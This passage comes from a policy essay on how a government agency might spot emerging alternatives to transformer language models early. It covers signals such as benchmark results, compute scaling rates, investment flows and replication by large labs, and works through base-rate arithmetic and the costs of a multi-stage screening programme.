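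| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Google's work on writing out intermediate steps, 2022 | 2 years |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Bednorz and Müller's first copper-oxide superconductor, 1986 | 1 year |

Someone who had known which signs to take seriously would have had between 10 months and 14 years of warning. But this list was easy to draw up in hindsight, and it leaves out the promising papers that led nowhere. The practical problem is telling the two kinds apart before the outcome is known.

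**Open benchmark results.** An unusually high score from a very small model is worth a closer look. The ARC Prize Foundation is best placed to notice one, because it tests unusual designs on puzzles that it keeps private, as it did with Sapient's model. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general models, and the UK's AI Security Institute measures hacking skill. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US government develop its own ability to measure frontier models, perhaps with Epoch's index and some private tests that companies cannot train for. Such an index would miss a system that cannot read questions or write answers, so an agency looking for outsiders would also need tests of how fast a system learns something new.

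**Performance per unit of compute.** The rate at which a method improves as it grows is more informative than its score at one size. Suppose a new design makes twice as many avoidable errors as a transformer at 10²⁰ operations, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts them by 30 per cent, compared with the 19 per cent that the MIT FutureTech group measured for the transformer. Then

tenfold increases needed to catch up = ln 2 ÷ ln(0.81 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 4.7

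and the new design would overtake the transformer at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That would cost roughly $15 million and is below every compute threshold now in law. Small errors of measurement matter a great deal, though. If the true figure were 27 per cent instead of 30, the two would not cross until about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and at 33 per cent they would cross at about 5 × 10²³. An analyst should therefore treat the result as a reason to train the new design at a larger size, and not as a forecast. Epoch AI and the MIT group make this kind of comparison for language models, mostly after a method has become standard. For other designs, an analyst often has only the developer's own paper.

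**A rival trend close to a threshold.** As with aircraft and the transatlantic record, an observer has to know how fast a rival is improving and what it still lacks. For today's challengers, the first step is to list the missing abilities. The tiny puzzle-solving models have yet to show that one model can learn several unrelated tasks without being retrained from scratch. Pathway's Dragon Hatchling has yet to show that it still matches transformers at 10 or 100 billion parameters. Prediction markets sometimes cover questions like these, as one did for the failed forecast about a new kind of language model, and they are an easy source of warnings if somebody writes the questions precisely.

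One signal is the movement of researchers and money, which reporters follow closely because a famous scientist's departure or a billion-dollar investment is news in itself. This signal works for companies such as AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, but it would have worked poorly for the Toronto group, which had little money until after its success. Investors also make mistakes, so a large investment is better evidence that a team can afford a big experiment than that its idea is good. A regulator could use this signal to decide which start-ups to contact before they have any revenue.

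**Replication by large labs.** If a leading lab spends its own compute on an outsider's idea, experts with a lot of private information think the idea may work. This is probably the most reliable signal, but outsiders seldom see it because the leading labs keep most of their methods secret. It may also come late, because in Alexander's account the labs have no reason to try alternatives while scaling still works. The evaluators Amodei wants inside frontier companies could help, since they would have roughly the access of an employee. A government could ask them to report, in confidence, which outside methods had done surprisingly well in the company's experiments. This would go beyond their proposed job, which covers only the company's own safety practices.

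### Most alarms would be false

Promising projects are so much more common than important ones that even a good screen would mostly flag projects that don't matter. Suppose that 10,000 projects are under way and 1 in 1,000 matters, so that there are 10 to find. A first check catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 9 projects that matter and about 500 that do not:

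share of flags that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 499.5) ≈ 1.8 per cent

The flag is still useful, since a flagged project is about 18 times as likely to matter as one picked at random. But anyone told only that the check is "90 per cent accurate" will badly overestimate the danger. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and if the true figure were 1 in 10,000, only about 0.2 per cent of flags would be real.

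The remedy is to add checks and spend more on each project as fewer remain. The next table assumes that every check has the same error rates as the first and that their mistakes are independent. The costs are illustrative. The last is roughly what the compute for the Chinchilla experiments would cost at the rental price.

| Check | Projects checked | Cost of each | Total cost | Real projects left | False alarms left |
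|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper and its test results | 10,000 | $50 | $0.5 million | 9 | 500 |
| Repeat the main experiment at small scale | 509 | $5,000 | $2.5 million | 8 | 25 |
| Train the method at several larger sizes | 33 | $270,000 | $8.9 million | 7 | 1 |

After three checks, about 85 per cent of the remaining projects are real, and the whole programme has cost about $12 million. Training all 10,000 methods at larger sizes would have cost $2.7 billion.

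A false alarm at the first check costs only $5,000 to correct, but no later check can recover a project that the first one missed. This suggests making the first check lenient. If it caught 99 per cent of the important projects and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the others, the programme would find 8.0 of the ten instead of 7.3 and cost about $31 million. Each extra discovery would cost about $26 million, which is cheap if a missed project could cause a catastrophe, but not if it would only have led to a better product.

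The assumption of independent mistakes is optimistic, because some good ideas, such as sparse attention, look harmful in small models. If five of the ten important ideas show no benefit at small scale, the second check will reject all five, and the programme will find fewer than four. Some projects should therefore skip the second check, for example when theory or a steep improvement with size suggests gains at larger scale. The best way to catch the rest is probably to fund more of the larger experiments.

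Given these numbers, an early flag should lead only to another inexpensive check, which the agency pays for. If every project that failed the first check had to undergo a $100,000 audit, about 500 harmless teams would pay a total of $50 million so that a regulator could find nine projects of concern. Many of those teams would be university groups that could not afford the audit. Legal duties should begin when the last check also flags a project.

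The agency would also have to decide whether to publish its results. A public shortlist of the most promising alternatives to language models would help the leading labs and anyone else who wanted to build one quickly. If the agency published its methods and error rates but kept the shortlist confidential, outsiders could judge the screen without seeing its findings.
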